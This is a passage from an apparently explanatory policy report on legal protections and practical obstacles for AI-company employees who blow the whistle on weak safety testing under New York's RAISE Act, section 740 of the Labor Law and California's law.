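Employees must otherwise rely on the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, which the RAISE Act leaves in place. *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* (New York State Senate) covers current and former employees and individual contractors, which matters because AI companies often use contractors to test their models. The law protects these workers when they report to a public body something they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". A tester who reported a weak test could therefore be protected even if the test turned out to be legal.

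Before going to a public body, the employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. An engineer who answered the alert by going straight to the portal could lose the law's protection. Two of the law's five exceptions cover an employee who reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence, or that the supervisor already knows and won't act. The engineer in the example could probably rely on the second exception, since a manager made the decision.

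The requirement to tell a supervisor does not apply to someone who gives information to a public body that is already investigating the matter. The office could therefore open an investigation early and then interview staff, who would be better protected than the person who sent the original tip.

An employee who suffers retaliation has two years to sue, and can win back the job, lost pay and legal costs. The court can also order punitive damages if the retaliation was wilful, and a civil penalty of up to $10,000. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much about every ten minutes. If the court decides the claim had no basis, it can make the employee pay the employer's legal fees.

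California's law is more specific. It bars frontier developers from using contracts or retaliation to silence staff who handle critical safety risks, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*. New York's general law is broader in that it covers contractors and dangers well short of a catastrophe, according to Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Many frontier AI staff work in California, and an engineer in San Francisco who wrote to New York's portal would probably have to rely on Californian or federal law for protection.

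### Why employees may not come forward

Section 740 does not mention confidentiality agreements, and employees have reason to worry about them. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes how OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign very broad nondisclosure and nondisparagement terms or lose their vested shares, a practice that became public in May 2024. OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. Federal trade secrets law protects people who confidentially give secrets to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law, but an employee would need to know that, and a weak test may not violate any law.

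Owning shares in their company can discourage employees from reporting problems, even when no contract restricts them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests that employees may censor themselves with outside reviewers when they benefit from a model's release or a rise in the company's value. New York offers little to offset this incentive. US financial regulators pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties their tips produce. At those rates, a first RAISE Act penalty would yield a reward of at most $300,000, which may be much less than an employee's shares are worth.

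*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) has the best recent figures on retaliation. They studied 30 whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 and found that 57 to 67 per cent suffered retaliation. Only 13 per cent had reported anonymously. They drew their sample from lists of well-known cases, which probably include too few anonymous sources and leave out everyone who stayed silent, so the retaliation figure may not apply to someone who uses the portal and is never identified.

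Employees who report may still find it hard to stay anonymous. If only eight people knew about the ten-try run, and the company can see who opened the log files, it may soon guess who the source was. The office can reduce this risk by asking sources to describe documents instead of copying them and by delaying the subpoena, although a delay gives the company more time to delete the records.

Reports may also come too late. At least two-thirds of the people Beri and Baker studied made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That is quick enough for a long-running fraud, but a frontier developer may have replaced the model the report is about by then.

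Employees may not trust the internal channels they are usually expected to try first under section 740. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders, interviewed current and former staff of frontier AI companies and found that many did not know, understand or trust their employer's reporting system, according to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that OpenAI's channels ran through the legal team that would also defend the company. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored eight AI companies. Three received 10 for explicitly protecting staff who report violations of safety frameworks, and the other five received zero. All eight received zero for training staff in how to report.

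Nobody has published a count of the tips that New York's portal has received from AI workers. AIWI has listed six AI whistleblowers whose names are public. All of them tried internal channels before going outside, and the company changed something each time, but cases that changed nothing are less likely to become known. In June 2026, AIWI was still collecting answers to an anonymous survey that asked staff at six frontier developers what stops them from speaking up. California should produce the first official figures, because its Attorney General must begin publishing annual summaries of whistleblower reports by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. New York's law requires DIGIT to publish annual figures on critical safety incidents from 2028, but it does not require anyone to count tips from employees.
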